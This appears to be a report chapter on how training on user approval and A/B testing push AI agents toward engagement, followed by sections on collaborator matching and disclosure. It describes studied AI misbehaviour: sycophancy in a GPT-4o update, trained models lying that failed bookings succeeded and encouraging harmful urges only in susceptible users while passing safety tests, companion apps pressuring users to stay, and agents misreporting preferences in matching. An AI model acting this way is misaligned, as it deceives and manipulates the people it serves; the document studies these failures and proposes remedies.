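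Even so, the experiment suggests that recommendations can be useful when they differ from a user's own preferences, and that the right amount of difference varies from person to person. Moribe and Ushiama propose letting users set that amount themselves. For Lena, a small difference might mean a talk on how insurers model rare storms, and a large one might mean a local choir that needs altos. If she has a deadline in three days, she can turn the recommendations off until Friday.

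## How training and product testing pull agents back to engagement

A developer can set out to build an agent that stays quiet while a user is writing and still end up with one that keeps the user talking. Language models learn much of their manner from ratings, and developers choose between versions of a product by testing them on users. If the ratings and the tests both reward what people like at the time, each round of improvement makes the agent a little more like a feed built for engagement.

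### Training on approval

Developers first train a language model to predict text, then adjust it with reinforcement learning. The model writes answers to a prompt, a reward signal scores them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, the scores come from people's judgements of the answers, usually through a second model trained to predict those judgements. Developers can pay people to judge the answers or use free ratings from users, such as a thumbs up or down.

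A user who rates an answer immediately can judge it only by what she knows at the time. Suppose Lena has estimated the size of a once-in-a-century flood from twelve years of river records, and asks the agent whether the estimate looks sound. A candid answer would send her back for more data, while a flattering one would let her carry on until a reviewer rejects her paper. She may well give the flattering answer a thumbs up, and she won't go back to change it after the rejection. Training on such ratings can teach the agent to tell users what pleases them at the expense of what is true or useful, a habit researchers call sycophancy.

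Slow harms are even harder to detect. Denton and colleagues cite a year-long study of cancer specialists whose use of AI at first made them more productive, but whose expertise gradually declined. Ratings of single answers would have captured the early productivity gain but missed this decline.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

In late April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT, and began withdrawing the update three days after the rollout finished. The updated model flattered people and also validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act impulsively, according to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025).

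The update combined several changes, including better use of user feedback, memory and fresher data. One change added a reward signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from ChatGPT users. Each change had looked beneficial when OpenAI tested it alone, but OpenAI's early assessment was that together they had weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

A small example shows how this can happen. Suppose the main signal gives Lena's candid answer 0.9 and the flattering one 0.6. The developer then tries two new signals that both favour agreeable answers. Each gives the candid answer 0.5 and the flattering one 0.9, and each counts half as much as the main signal. (OpenAI has not published its real weights, so these are invented.)

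| Signals in use | Candid answer | Flattering answer |
|---|---|---|
| Main signal | 0.90 | 0.60 |
| Main signal and either new one | 1.15 | 1.05 |
| All three | 1.40 | 1.50 |

With either addition alone, the candid answer still wins. With both, the model learns to flatter.

OpenAI's checks before launch did not stop the update. Its standard evaluations generally looked good, and the small group of users who tried the model in a live test seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, but none of the evaluations used for launch decisions measured sycophancy. OpenAI launched the update because of the positive signals from users. Those signals were a poor check for sycophancy because the live tests measure thumbs ratings, among other things, and OpenAI had just trained the model to get favourable ones.

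Afterwards OpenAI said it would add sycophancy tests to its launch process, give more weight to hands-on testing, and treat behaviour problems as grounds for blocking a launch even when live tests look good. It had admitted in its first statement, quoted in *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), that it "focused too much on short-term feedback". But in its longer post-mortem, OpenAI did not promise to stop training on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which it described as often useful. *GPT 4o Sycophancy Post Mortem* reports that Ryan Lowe, a former OpenAI employee, thinks including them at all is risky.

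This account comes entirely from OpenAI, the company that made the mistake. OpenAI has not shown how the model would have behaved without the thumbs-up and thumbs-down signal, so we can't tell how much of the flattery came from that one change. Still, the episode shows that a large developer with several layers of testing can accidentally ship a noticeably sycophantic model.

### When a few users reward bad answers

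*On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) found that a model trained on user feedback may learn to flatter even when only a few users reward flattery. The team took Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model already trained to be safe, and had it talk to simulated users, played by other language models, who rated its answers. They then trained it on the best- and worst-rated conversations and repeated the process over several rounds.

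In one setting, the model tried to book a flight or similar ticket, and the booking tool returned an error that the user could not see. Users gave poor ratings when they heard about the error, so the model learned to claim that the booking had gone through, or to ask whether the user really wanted to go to New York in such weather. In another setting, users described an urge to do something harmful, such as taking drugs, and approved when the model encouraged them. Within a few rounds, the model learned to encourage them.

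The researchers then changed these therapy-like conversations so that only some users rewarded encouragement. Background notes described those users as gullible or over-dependent on the chatbot, and the rest as independent. Even when the gullible or over-dependent users were 2% of the total, the model learned to encourage them while still giving everyone else proper advice.

The arithmetic of average approval explains why a majority offers no protection. In this invented example, most users approve of candid advice and a few approve of encouragement:

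| What the model does | Approval from the 98% | Approval from the 2% | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gives everyone candid advice | 80% | 20% | 78.8% |
| Encourages everyone | 10% | 90% | 11.6% |
| Encourages only the 2% | 80% | 90% | 80.2% |

If the model can tell susceptible users from the rest, it can behave differently with each group. Overall approval rises by 1.4 percentage points, which looks like a modest improvement, and 98% of users see no change. Public tests for sycophancy and toxicity also failed to distinguish the model trained with 2% susceptible users from the original.

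Williams and colleagues tried two remedies. Mixing ordinary safety examples into the training, up to 75% of the data, did little to reduce the harm in the therapy-like conversations but improved the model's scores on safety tests. Using another model to filter harmful conversations out of the training data worked better in some settings. For bookings, the trained model stopped lying but learned to talk users out of booking, which the filter was worse at recognising.

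This was a simulation with small models (the largest had 27 billion parameters) and no real people, and the researchers call one of their four settings unrealistic. In the main runs, user approval was the only reward, whereas a commercial developer combines it with other signals. The result suggests that training on approval can teach a model to treat some users worse if those users reward harmful answers and the model can recognise them. A large product seems likely to have such users. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* reported that ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users, and 2% of that is ten million people. An agent with a memory may well be able to recognise them.

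### Training for use and for winning

Some developers have optimised for engagement openly. Chai Research runs an app where people chat with invented friends, mentors and fictional characters. *Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users* (Irvine, Boubert and colleagues, 2023) describes how the company kept people chatting with these characters for longer. The company trained a second, much smaller model to predict from past chats how users would react to a reply, rather than retraining the chatbot on engagement. The chatbot then wrote four replies to each message, and the app showed the one predicted to get the best reaction.

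In a thirty-day live test, new users received replies chosen with one of three predictors or with no predictor. The table shows the change compared with no predictor.

| What the predictor looked for | Conversation length | Users active on day 30 |
|---|---|---|
| The conversation continues | +23.6% | +12.1% |
| The user doesn't ask for a different reply | +3.6% | +24.7% |
| Both | +16.8% | +30.3% |

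The predictor that lengthened conversations the most improved retention the least. This fits Kleinberg and colleagues' argument that long sessions are different from a wish to return. Avoiding bad replies seems to have brought users back more than prolonging conversations did. But Irvine and colleagues did not measure whether users were better off, so even the result in the third row may partly reflect habit.

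The experiment used real users, so there is no gap between simulation and product. It is mainly of historical interest because the chatbot was tiny by current standards, and the paper is rough. Some results have an "X" in place of a number, and the largest increase in conversation length is "up to 70%" in the abstract but about 51% in the tables. The method would still work with a better model. A developer could use it to optimize an agent for engagement without changing the underlying model, so any promise about how that model was trained would remain true.

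Competition creates a similar pressure even when no one measures engagement. El and Zou (2025), in *Moloch's Bargain*, trained two small models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, to win over an audience. The models wrote sales pitches from product descriptions, campaign statements from candidates' biographies, and social media posts from news articles. Twenty simulated people each chose between two messages at a time. Training reinforced the majority's choice and, in the version shown here, also taught the model to predict the audience's reasons. Another model then checked the messages for false claims.

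| Task and model | Contests won against the untrained model | False claims before | False claims after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sales, Qwen | 50.5% | 0.9% | 1.3% |
| Sales, Llama | 55.9% | 2.3% | 2.6% |
| Elections, Qwen | 53.0% | 5.7% | 7.2% |
| Elections, Llama | 54.9% | 5.1% | 6.4% |
| Social media, Qwen | 57.5% | 1.7% | 4.8% |
| Social media, Llama | 52.4% | 7.8% | 5.5% |

False claims became more common in five of the six cases, although the models had instructions to stay truthful. One trained model wrote that a watch case was made of silicone, which was not in the product description. Another raised the death toll of a bombing from 78 to 80.

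The headline figures make the effect sound larger than it is. In their abstract, El and Zou report a 188.6% rise in disinformation on social media, which is Qwen's increase from 1.7% to 4.8% of posts. For elections, they pair a 4.9% gain in votes with a 22.3% rise in disinformation, but the first figure is for Llama and the second is for Qwen. When they repeated the experiment with a differently described audience, misleading sales claims rose again, but election disinformation did not rise on average.

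El and Zou also asked real people to choose between sales pitches, and they chose the trained model's pitch 56.2% of the time, close to the simulated result. So the gain in persuasiveness carries over to people, at least for short product descriptions. It is less clear that the falsehoods would. Real customers have prior knowledge, return goods and write angry reviews, and El and Zou accept that this could discourage fabrication. The concern for Lena's agent is narrower. If its developer trained it on how often statisticians reply to its messages, it could learn to describe her half-finished analysis as nearly done.

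### Pressure to stay after a goodbye

Companion apps offer a chatbot as a friend or partner. *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp, 2025) examines how apps already on the market respond when a user says goodbye. Across three sets of chatbot conversations, users said goodbye in between 11.5% and 23.2% of them, so an app often has a clear sign that the user wants to leave.

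The researchers tested six popular apps with 200 conversations each. GPT-4o played the user, exchanged four messages with the companion and then said goodbye. Two people classified the replies. On five of the apps, 37.4% of the replies put emotional pressure on the user to stay, ranging from 13.5% on Chai to 59% on PolyBuzz. On the sixth, a well-being app called Flourish, none did.

They then tested such replies on 1,161 American adults, who chatted with an AI companion for fifteen minutes, said goodbye and could leave whenever they liked. In a separate experiment, 1,137 people read one of the replies and rated, among other things, how likely they would be to stop using the app.

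| Reply to the goodbye | Further messages | Further seconds | Intention to quit (0–100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 0.23 | 16 | 46 |
| Has one more thing to say | 3.60 | 98 | 43 |
| "Grabs" the user's arm | 1.59 | 63 | 74 |
| Demands an answer | 1.46 | 55 | 60 |
| Asks if the user is leaving already | 0.98 | 43 | 48 |
| Says it exists only for the user | 0.93 | 42 | 70 |

Every kind of pressure kept people in the conversation longer. They stayed because they were curious about what the chatbot was holding back, or wrote a few more words because they were annoyed, not because they were enjoying themselves. In a sample of the conversations that continued, 75% of users said again that they wanted to leave, many of them politely.

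The study doesn't establish why the apps behave this way. De Freitas and colleagues treat the replies as tactics that serve the companies' interest in longer use, but they observed only the outputs. On three of the apps they picked popular characters at random, and any clingy ones may have been written that way. Chai had the lowest rate of such replies among the five apps, even though its researchers had published a method for prolonging conversations two years earlier. The experiments also used paid participants who were new to the chatbot. Longer use might strengthen the effect or teach people to ignore it, although the result was the same after five minutes of chat as after fifteen.

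### Selection by A/B test

An app could end up with these replies even if nobody decides to manipulate its users. An A/B test compares two versions of a product on randomly chosen groups of live users. Suppose a company tests the neutral goodbye against the other five and keeps whichever leads to the most messages, as long as people don't say they will quit. Going by De Freitas and colleagues' figures, it would drop the reply with the grabbed arm and the one where the companion exists only for its user, because people dislike them. It would keep the effective "one more thing". People also rated that reply as more manipulative than the neutral one, but didn't mind it enough to leave. In Karpas's interview with him, *When Users Say 'Goodbye' to AI* (2026), De Freitas similarly calls tactics that people don't register particularly pernicious.

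Most changes to a product are much less dramatic than this. Here are four that the developer of Lena's agent might test, with invented effects:

| Change | Use of the agent | Users' progress on their goals |
|---|---|---|
| Ends each answer with an offer to do more | +2% | 0 |
| Chats a little before starting a task | +1% | −1% |
| Finds a suitable co-author in fewer attempts | −3% | +5% |
| Ends the conversation when the task is done | −2% | +1% |

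A team that launches whatever raises use will adopt the first two changes and reject the other two, which would have helped users most. Each decision looks harmless, and somebody could defend it as friendlier or more helpful, but use rises by about 3% while progress falls by 1%. Small effects also compound, so 25 launches that each raise use by 1% raise it by 28% in total.

Product testing selects for any difference between versions that raises engagement, including differences nobody has identified. A new model may differ from the old one in thousands of small behaviours. If one of these is ending replies with a question, and that keeps people typing, the test favours the new model and the behaviour comes with it.

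Short tests can also mislead, as they would have with the quality scores at Facebook and YouTube. If an agent finishes tasks quickly and users come back with the next one three months later, a two-week test would show only a drop in use.

A/B tests can measure outcomes other than engagement, and randomisation is still the best way to find out what a change does. The problem is choosing an outcome because its data is plentiful and quick to collect.

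### What memory and personal details add

An agent needs to know Lena's goals to serve them, but the same information can help it please her instead. OpenAI has seen ChatGPT's memory make sycophancy worse in some cases, but has no evidence that it does so broadly.

Kelley and Riedl (2026), in *Personalization Increases Affective Alignment but Has Role-Dependent Effects on Epistemic Independence*, tested nine language models with and without a short description of the user, including details such as age, job, education and personality. They distinguish between a model becoming warmer and more validating, which may just be politeness, and becoming more likely to accept the user's beliefs.

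Personal details generally made the models warmer and more hesitant. The effect on accepting the user's beliefs depended on the model's role:

- When people asked for personal advice, models with the description were more likely to question how the user had framed the problem.
- When people asked whether they had behaved badly, the description made no difference to how far the models accepted their framing or held them responsible.
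- In debates, it made the models more open to the user's side. In a longer test with one model, rebuttals full of personal experience made it abandon its position more often than generic ones did.

So knowing about a user doesn't have to make an agent servile, and it can make an adviser less so. But an agent can take on both roles in one conversation. Lena asks which statistician to approach, and the agent advises against someone who has dropped out of two projects. She replies that she has known him since they were students and that everyone deserves another chance. She is now arguing with the agent, and the tested model gave way to this kind of long, personal reply.

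These results come from invented users, and another language model judged the answers. A paragraph about someone's personality also contains much less information than a year of conversations, so the experiment can't show the effects of a long memory.

### Countermeasures

Each of these pressures has a fairly direct but incomplete remedy. Delayed labels address the bias towards what pleases at once. If the reward for Lena's flood estimate is delayed until she knows what the reviewer thought, a candid answer has a chance of scoring higher. But delayed ratings are scarce. To detect a rise from 60% to 62% in the share of recommendations that users endorse a month later, a developer needs about 9,500 answers in each group. If one user in twenty answers, that means 190,000 users per group. ChatGPT easily has enough users for this, but a new company wouldn't, and it would be tempted to go back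 to counting messages.

To stop an agent from earning better delayed ratings by changing its user, the developer can subtract a penalty for the change that the agent causes:

reward = later rating − λ × (change in preferences beyond what would have happened anyway)

In the newsletter example, steering Lena scored 9 and helping with her paper scored 8, but steering shifted her preferences by three hours a week. Helping with the paper becomes the better choice if λ is above 1/3 of a point per hour. The developer would have to estimate the normal change in preferences from similar users who had a different agent or none. The penalty covers only the preferences that somebody thought to measure, and the booking experiment suggests that training would lead the agent to shift the others.

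Developers can set separate launch criteria so that A/B tests don't select versions on use alone. They decide in advance that a version fails if it flatters users more, slows their progress or resists their goodbyes, however much people use it. In the table of four changes, a rule against any loss of progress would have stopped the second. The third and fourth lower use, so they would still have been rejected unless progress also counted in favour of a launch. OpenAI's promise to block launches over behaviour is likewise a rule that can stop a launch but not support one, and it depends on managers being willing to hold back a version that users appear to love. In April 2025, OpenAI's managers launched a version despite a warning from their own testers.

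Outside rules don't yet do much to counter the pull toward engagement. Karpas reports that most state chatbot bills in the US focus on disclosure, such as regular reminders that the user is talking to software. The people in De Freitas and colleagues' experiments stayed in the conversation even though they already knew that. El and Zou found that OpenAI's service for customising its models rejected their election data, but they met no comparable barrier with their sales or social media data.

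### What developers' written standards ask

Developers also publish documents that describe how their models should behave. OpenAI's Model Spec already discouraged sycophancy when the April 2025 update went out. In October 2025 the company added a section on users' ties to the real world, which discourages behaviour that could isolate people or make them emotionally reliant on the assistant. Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models, published in January 2026, says Claude should be engaging only in the way that a trusted person who cares about us is engaging. It accepts reliance that the user would endorse on reflection. For example, someone who asks for code may not want to learn programming.

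That is close to the standard of endorsed goals, and because the text is clear, testers can compare a model's behaviour with it. But there is little public evidence on how well models comply. The GPT-4o update is a documented failure. Kelley and Riedl tested nine models, including Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5, but not for compliance with any developer's rules, and extra warmth towards a user doesn't necessarily break those rules. OpenAI concedes that stating its goals is not enough without strong evaluations.

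Compliance with a broadly worded rule is harder to check. People could argue about whether almost any conversation violates "Don't foster excessive reliance." Lena's agent could have a much narrower rule that anyone could test in an afternoon. It would have to say goodbye when she does, unless something she has asked it to watch will expire before she is likely to return.

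## Recommending people: finding collaborators

Recommending a person is harder than recommending an article, because the person has to agree. When Lena's agent suggests a paper on rare floods, it only has to predict whether the paper will help her, and thousands of other people can read it that day. A statistician also has to want to do the work, and may have room for only two new projects a year. Lena also needs someone with different expertise, since another flood hydrologist would probably have the same gap in their knowledge.

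In reciprocal recommendation, a system recommends one person to another and succeeds only if both agree. Palomares, Porcel and colleagues (2020), in *Reciprocal Recommender Systems*, contrast this with suggestions of whom to follow on Twitter, where one person's interest is enough. They add that after two people accept a match, they may become unavailable to everyone else and may stop using the system. Most of the research they survey is about dating and recruitment, where each person looks for someone in a separate group. Researchers looking for co-authors are more like a single group, in which anyone might match with anyone else.

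### Two people have to say yes

A reciprocal recommender makes two predictions for each pair and combines them into one score:

match score = φ(chance that Lena chooses the candidate, chance that the candidate accepts)

The developer chooses φ, the rule for combining the two. Suppose Lena would choose a famous statistician with probability 0.5, and he would accept with probability 0.1 if asked. She would choose a lesser-known statistician with probability 0.3, who would accept with probability 0.4 if asked. Multiplying the two probabilities for each statistician gives the chance that he or she ends up working with Lena, which is 0.05 for the famous one and 0.12 for the lesser-known one. A system that used only Lena's preferences would recommend the famous statistician, even though she is less likely to end up working with him.

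Palomares and colleagues report that developers often use some kind of average instead, such as a weighted mean or the harmonic mean, which stays low if either number is low. The choice matters when a candidate is very attractive and almost certain to refuse, like the head of a national institute in this table:

| Candidate | Lena chooses | Candidate accepts | Product | Harmonic mean | Ordinary mean |
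|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Famous statistician | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.05 | 0.17 | 0.30 |
| Lesser-known statistician | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.12 | 0.34 | 0.35 |
| Head of a national institute | 0.9 | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.04 | 0.46 |

The ordinary mean puts the head of the institute first, although Lena has about a 2% chance of working with her.

The product still leaves out how much the work would be worth. If the famous statistician's help were worth more than 2.4 times as much to Lena, he would be the better choice despite the lower odds. The agent also has little evidence for estimating whether someone will accept. Busy researchers often don't reply to requests they don't want, so a refusal looks the same as an overlooked email, and someone who has just joined has no record at all.

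### Similar people and useful people

Researchers use the term "professional social matching" for software that brings people together for work, including hiring, mentoring and joint projects. On their own, people tend to pick colleagues who resemble them, know the same people or work nearby. A system that learns from those choices will repeat them. It may accurately predict whom a user would have met anyway, but that is little help to the user.

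Methods borrowed from online shops also work badly here. A shop can reasonably suggest a book to one customer because another with similar tastes liked it, but a statistician who was ideal for Lena's colleague may be useless to Lena, because the two hydrologists need different things from a collaborator. The software may also send everybody to the same well-connected person if that person is a plausible match for them all.

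People who share working habits trust each other more easily, and two people who think alike may finish a short project faster. Differences are more useful for developing new ideas, and researchers haven't settled on the right balance between similarity and difference. A sensible rule for Lena would be to look for collaborators with similar working habits and different knowledge.

*Cognibit* (2026) describes a social app whose matching formula favours resemblance. It scores each of 200 candidates as follows:

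score = 0.60 × similar personality + 0.25 × shared interests + 0.10 × diversity + 0.05 × detail in the profile

The best candidates then go through a short simulated conversation between AI versions of the two users. The final score is 70% the first score and 30% the rating of that conversation. Suppose someone used the app to find a co-author, though it wasn't built for that. A fellow hydrologist gets 0.8, 0.9, 0.1 and 0.5 on the four measures, and a statistician gets 0.5, 0.3, 0.9 and 0.5, which gives them first scores of 0.74 and 0.49. Even if the statistician gets as far as the conversation, its rating would have to be about 0.58 higher than the hydrologist's, on a scale from 0 to 1, to put the statistician ahead.

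LinkedIn has run the largest experiments on which kinds of connections help people. Its "People You May Know" feature combines predictions of whether a member will send an invitation, whether the other person will accept it, and how much the two will interact afterwards. It is therefore a reciprocal recommender with engagement as one of its targets. In 2015 and 2019, LinkedIn randomly varied the feature for more than 20 million members, so that some formed more weak ties (connections with few mutual contacts) and others formed more strong ones.

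Researchers from LinkedIn and three universities counted how often members later joined a company where a new contact already worked. Strong ties were associated with more of these moves in the raw data, but weaker ties led to more of them in a randomised comparison. The chance of a move rose with the number of shared contacts up to about ten and then fell, and it was highest for pairs who rarely messaged each other. This is presumably because close contacts hear about the same openings, while acquaintances know of others. In the 2019 data, weak ties led to more job applications in highly digital industries, while strong ties did so in industries that use less software.

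This supports looking outside Lena's own circle, but it doesn't mean her agent should look for someone with exactly ten shared contacts. A job lead takes one message, whereas a paper takes months of work with the same person, and trust matters more in that work. Well under 1% of the new connections led to a job move. The experiments also couldn't make anyone accept a suggestion, and the members who saw the suggestions were slightly younger and more active in looking for work.

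### When everyone asks the same people

The lesser-known statistician has a 0.4 chance of accepting only while few others are asking her. If 30 users' agents discover her and she has room for two projects, that chance drops to about 0.07. The product for her and Lena then falls to 0.02, below the product for Lena and the famous statistician. *Matching Theory-based Recommender Systems in Online Dating* (2022) notes that reciprocal scores rarely account for how many matches each person can handle.

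Economists call this problem congestion. Suppose 1,000 agents each send 20 invitations among the same 50 people, and each of the 50 can take on two projects. The table compares this with a rule that lets each agent send only one invitation, assuming that invitations are spread evenly and each takes two minutes to read.

| | 20 invitations per agent | 1 invitation per agent |
|---|---|---|
| Invitations each person receives | 400 | 20 |
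| Reading time for each person | 13 hours 20 minutes | 40 minutes |
| Chance that one invitation succeeds | 0.5% | 10% |
| Chance that a user finds someone | about 10% | 10% |

The extra 19 invitations don't help the users as a group, because there are only 100 places either way. But if Lena's agent sent one while everyone else's sent 20, her chance would fall to 0.5%. Sending all 20 is therefore in each user's own interest, so the developer can't solve the problem by making agents more loyal to their users.

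*Optimal Signaling Mechanisms for One-round Matching Markets* (2026) attributes congestion in job markets to applying having become almost effortless. Agents remove most of the effort that remains. *When Shippers Become Algorithms* (2026), a paper on freight markets, cites earlier research showing that congestion makes people on matching platforms worse off and that limiting or redirecting applications reverses this harm.

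A cap can apply to the sender or the recipient. *Beyond Personalization* (2019) describes MEET, a dating recommender that filters out people who have gone over an "availability budget". A statistician could similarly set a budget of ten requests a month, after which agents would suggest someone else. The developer has to decide which ten get through. Accepting the first ten would favor the fastest agents, so a monthly draw or a ranking by fit would be fairer.

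Limiting how many messages people can send can also make each message more informative. Anyone can write "you are my first choice" in a cover letter, so employers have little reason to believe it. Some job markets therefore let applicants signal real interest, and in medical fellowships the number of signals varies widely between specialties. If Lena could send only three signals a year, a statistician who received one would learn that she was serious. Users might get around the limit by opening several accounts, so the limit works only if the system checks who they are.

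The system could also charge a fee for each invitation. If joint work is worth €600 to each user and each person receives N invitations, one more invitation is worth about €600 × 2/N to its sender, so agents should stop sending when this value falls to the fee. A €5 fee would reduce the number of invitations each person receives from 400 to only about 240. Reducing it to 40 would take a €30 fee, which many doctoral students couldn't afford. The system could refund the fee whenever the recipient thought the request was reasonable. It could also give everyone the same number of tokens instead, but this would amount to a cap on invitations.

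With mutual opt-in, the system asks each person privately and introduces them only if both say yes. Neither has to refuse the other directly, but answering the system's questions still takes time, so it makes sense to ask the person with more time first. If the system asks Lena first and she says yes to 30% of suggestions, it asks the statistician about only that 30%.

### Background networking

All of these remedies assume that agents send invitations. Forethought's sketch of "background networking" would let agents look for matches quietly and bother people only when they find a good one. It would work roughly like this:

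1. Each person gives an agent access to sources such as email, social media posts and chatbot history, or simply tells it what they want.
2. A language model turns this into a private profile of what the person wants and can offer. It can interview the person about whatever it is least sure of.
3. A registry organises these wants and offers so that other people's agents can search them without seeing the whole profile.
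4. When an agent finds a possible match, it learns just enough to judge whether the match is worth exploring.
5. If the match looks especially promising, the agents tell their users or take the first steps towards an introduction, at a moment when an interruption is worth it.

In her entry, Lena might ask for about 40 hours of help with extreme values and offer twelve years of river records and co-authorship. A statistician might want real data to test a new method and offer expertise in rare events. A similarity formula would rank this pair low, but the registry would match them because each offers what the other wants.

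Forethought thinks such tools are already technically feasible and sees privacy as the big challenge. If many people can search the registry, companies, governments or stalkers can use it to find out what individuals want. The rival research group would learn from Lena's entry that she can't do her own statistics. If nobody can see into the registry, criminals can use it to find accomplices and firms can use it to fix prices. Forethought suggests that a filter might control who sees which data, but it isn't sure how best to handle the trade-off. The right balance probably depends on what the registry is for. A registry that only matched hydrologists with statisticians could keep nearly everything private, because they could arrange little harm through it. That much privacy would be harder to justify in a general registry.

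The system also needs enough users. Suppose 30 statisticians in the world would suit Lena. If 2% of statisticians join, she can expect to find an average of 0.6 suitable people in the registry. If a small society for the study of extreme events persuades 40% of its members to join, and all 30 belong to it, she can expect to find twelve. Forethought similarly proposes starting with a single community, working with people who already make introductions there, and actively recruiting others who would benefit. It expects people to pay for good introductions, as they pay brokers, but thinks it will be harder to charge for identifying groups that don't exist yet.

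### Letting agents settle who works with whom

When many users want the same few people, agents could negotiate with one another or leave the decision to a central procedure. *Do Matching Mechanisms Work with LLM Agents?* (Hoshino, Kitadai and Nishino, 2026) compared the two. Five agents acted as applicants and five as companies or schools, running on GPT-5.2 or Gemini 2.5 Flash. Each was given its own ranking of the other side. In the negotiations, agents exchanged messages for up to 30 rounds, and applicants could apply at any time. In the central version, each applicant submitted a ranking and an algorithm determined the matches.

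One of the algorithms was deferred acceptance. Each applicant applies to their first choice. Each company provisionally keeps the applicant it likes best and rejects the others, who apply to their next choice. A company can drop the applicant it has kept if it prefers a later one, and this continues until every applicant has either been kept or has no companies left to apply to. If everyone reports their preferences honestly, the result is stable, meaning no applicant and company would both prefer each other to the partners they got. The researchers ran 100 trials in each of 30 settings.

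| Procedure | Trials that ended in a stable result |
|---|---|
| Negotiation in random pairs | At most 60% in any setting |
| Negotiation, with applicants choosing whom to talk to | Mostly below 70%, but close to 100% in a few settings |
| Deferred acceptance | At least 86% in every setting |

Applicants can't gain by misreporting their preferences under deferred acceptance. In the settings that allow a comparison with people, 95% of the agents reported honestly, compared with about 55% of human participants in an earlier experiment. But many agents manipulated a weaker procedure, in which companies accept applicants permanently in each round and applicants can gain by hiding their true first choice. The agents that did this often got a better partner. Hoshino and colleagues conclude that markets for agents may need stricter protection against manipulation than markets for people.

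These were tiny markets in which every agent knew everyone's preferences from the start, but Lena can't rank statisticians she has never heard of. *From Preference to Reciprocity* (2026) simulates a more realistic case, with 50 men and 50 women whose agents find out how much they like someone only when they meet. Deferred acceptance could still work where people can compare a short list. A conference might ask 50 hydrologists and 50 statisticians to read one another's summaries, rank their favourites and spend an hour with whoever the algorithm assigns.

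### Agents that meet before their users do

A summary doesn't show whether two people will get on, so several projects have agents representing them talk first. In *Love First, Know Later* (2025), two agents play two people on a speed date, and each writes thoughts that the other doesn't see. A third model then reads the conversation and rates the couple from 0 to 10, using ten earlier pairs as examples. Hoshino and colleagues report that a system of this kind predicted relationship stability significantly better than traditional methods. *Who are you?* (2026) suggests running thousands of such meetings to screen possible partners who have consented, to make dating less exhausting.

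The subtitle of *Can Your AI Twin Meet People for You?* (2026) distinguishes holding a conversation from judging another person as the user would. The judgment is much harder to imitate. Lena's agent could have a pleasant exchange with a statistician's agent about return periods, but whether she would find him tiresome by the third call depends on reactions she has never written down. If both agents run on the same language model, they may also get on better than their users would.

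Simulated dates can't settle whether agents' conversations identify collaborators better than profiles do. A convincing field trial would introduce real people, choosing some pairs by their agents' conversations and others by their profiles alone, and ask both people six weeks later whether they were working together. If 20% of profile-based introductions led to joint work and the conversations raised this to 30%, the trial would need about 290 introductions in each group. It should also introduce some pairs that the agents had rejected, to estimate how many good matches the agents missed.

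Products have arrived before such trials. Earlier apps, such as Brella and Grip, mostly let people at professional events browse short profiles and pick whom to meet. Clawborate, which lists finding co-authors among its uses, promises that agents will search, screen and talk first, and that people will step in once both sides see a real fit. Users can choose whether their agent only notifies them of a match, drafts a message or sends one itself. According to the site, only the two sides can see a conversation, and people should still decide whether to share contact details or commit to a project. Its home page offers no outside audit of these claims and no figures on how many introductions have led to joint work.

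### What an agent may disclose

An agent has to reveal something about Lena to find her a co-author, and each detail can help or harm her. If a statistician's agent knows that her deadline is in June, it can rule him out if he is away until July. But if it also knows that she has no other candidates, it can hold out for first authorship. The agent should therefore release information in stages:

| Stage | Lena's agent may reveal | It keeps back |
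|---|---|---|
| Search | Her broad field, the help she needs, rough hours | Her name and employer |
| Both agents see a possible fit | The research question, the month she needs help, what she offers | The draft, her doubts, other candidates |
| Lena approves the introduction | Her name, contact details and a summary she has read | Anything else she hasn't cleared |

Some information, such as Lena's health, her rejected papers and other people's emails, should stay out of every stage unless she decides to share it.

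Leaving out a name offers little protection in a small field. Perhaps 40 people do Lena's kind of flood forecasting, ten of them need help with extreme values, and three have a deadline in June. Yes-or-no answers can also identify someone, because each answer can halve the number of people the agent might be describing. Ten answers can pick out one person in a thousand. The registry should therefore limit how many questions an agent can ask before its own user has shown interest.

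Private details can also come out in small talk. In *Autonomy Reshapes How Personalization Affects Privacy Concerns and Trust in LLM Agents* (2025), participants' agents joined a scripted work meeting where a colleague, played by another agent, asked how things were going outside work and whether anything stressful was happening. A friendly agent with access to Lena's inbox could easily answer by mentioning her teaching review. An instruction to be discreet may fail when someone asks a clever question, so it is safer to give the agent in the conversation only the facts approved for that stage. A separate agent can keep the full profile.

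Lena's agent may decline to discuss other candidates, but it shouldn't lie, for example by inventing a rival offer. Forethought points out in its sketch of automated negotiation that no system can remove every incentive to misrepresent without giving up many good deals. The aim is to make lying rarely worthwhile and hard to plan.

### Detecting false profiles

A false profile might describe a person who doesn't exist, or exaggerate what a real person has done. A rival could also post a fake offer of statistical help to see who responds. Good writing is no longer evidence that a profile is accurate, since an agent can produce a convincing research summary in seconds.

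Outside evidence is more useful. The system can ask the user to reply from a university address, compare the profile with published papers, and contact a former co-author. Some checks can be done without exposing the person's records. Forethought describes an AI auditor that two parties hire together. It examines one side's confidential data, reports only on the agreed questions, and then deletes the data. For Lena, it might confirm that a statistician has finished three joint projects in the past two years, without naming the projects. Forethought considers this technically difficult because useful versions would have to be very reliable.

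Any automatic check will also flag honest people. Suppose 20 of 1,000 profiles are false, and a check catches 90% of them but wrongly flags 5% of the rest. It will flag 18 false profiles and 49 honest ones, so nearly three in four of the people it flags are honest. The system should ask anyone flagged for more evidence, and remove their profile only if they can't provide any.

Exaggeration is harder to catch in advance, because nobody can look up whether a statistician has four free hours a week. Lena will know by May, so the agent can ask both collaborators at that point how much time each has put in, compare their answers with what they promised in their profiles, and correct its estimates before recommending either of them again.

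## Who pays for the agent: advertising, commissions and subscriptions

An agent that reads papers, searches registries and writes to statisticians for Lena costs money to run. Lena, her employer or a company that wants to sell her something can pay for it. Who pays affects how the agent is likely to go wrong.

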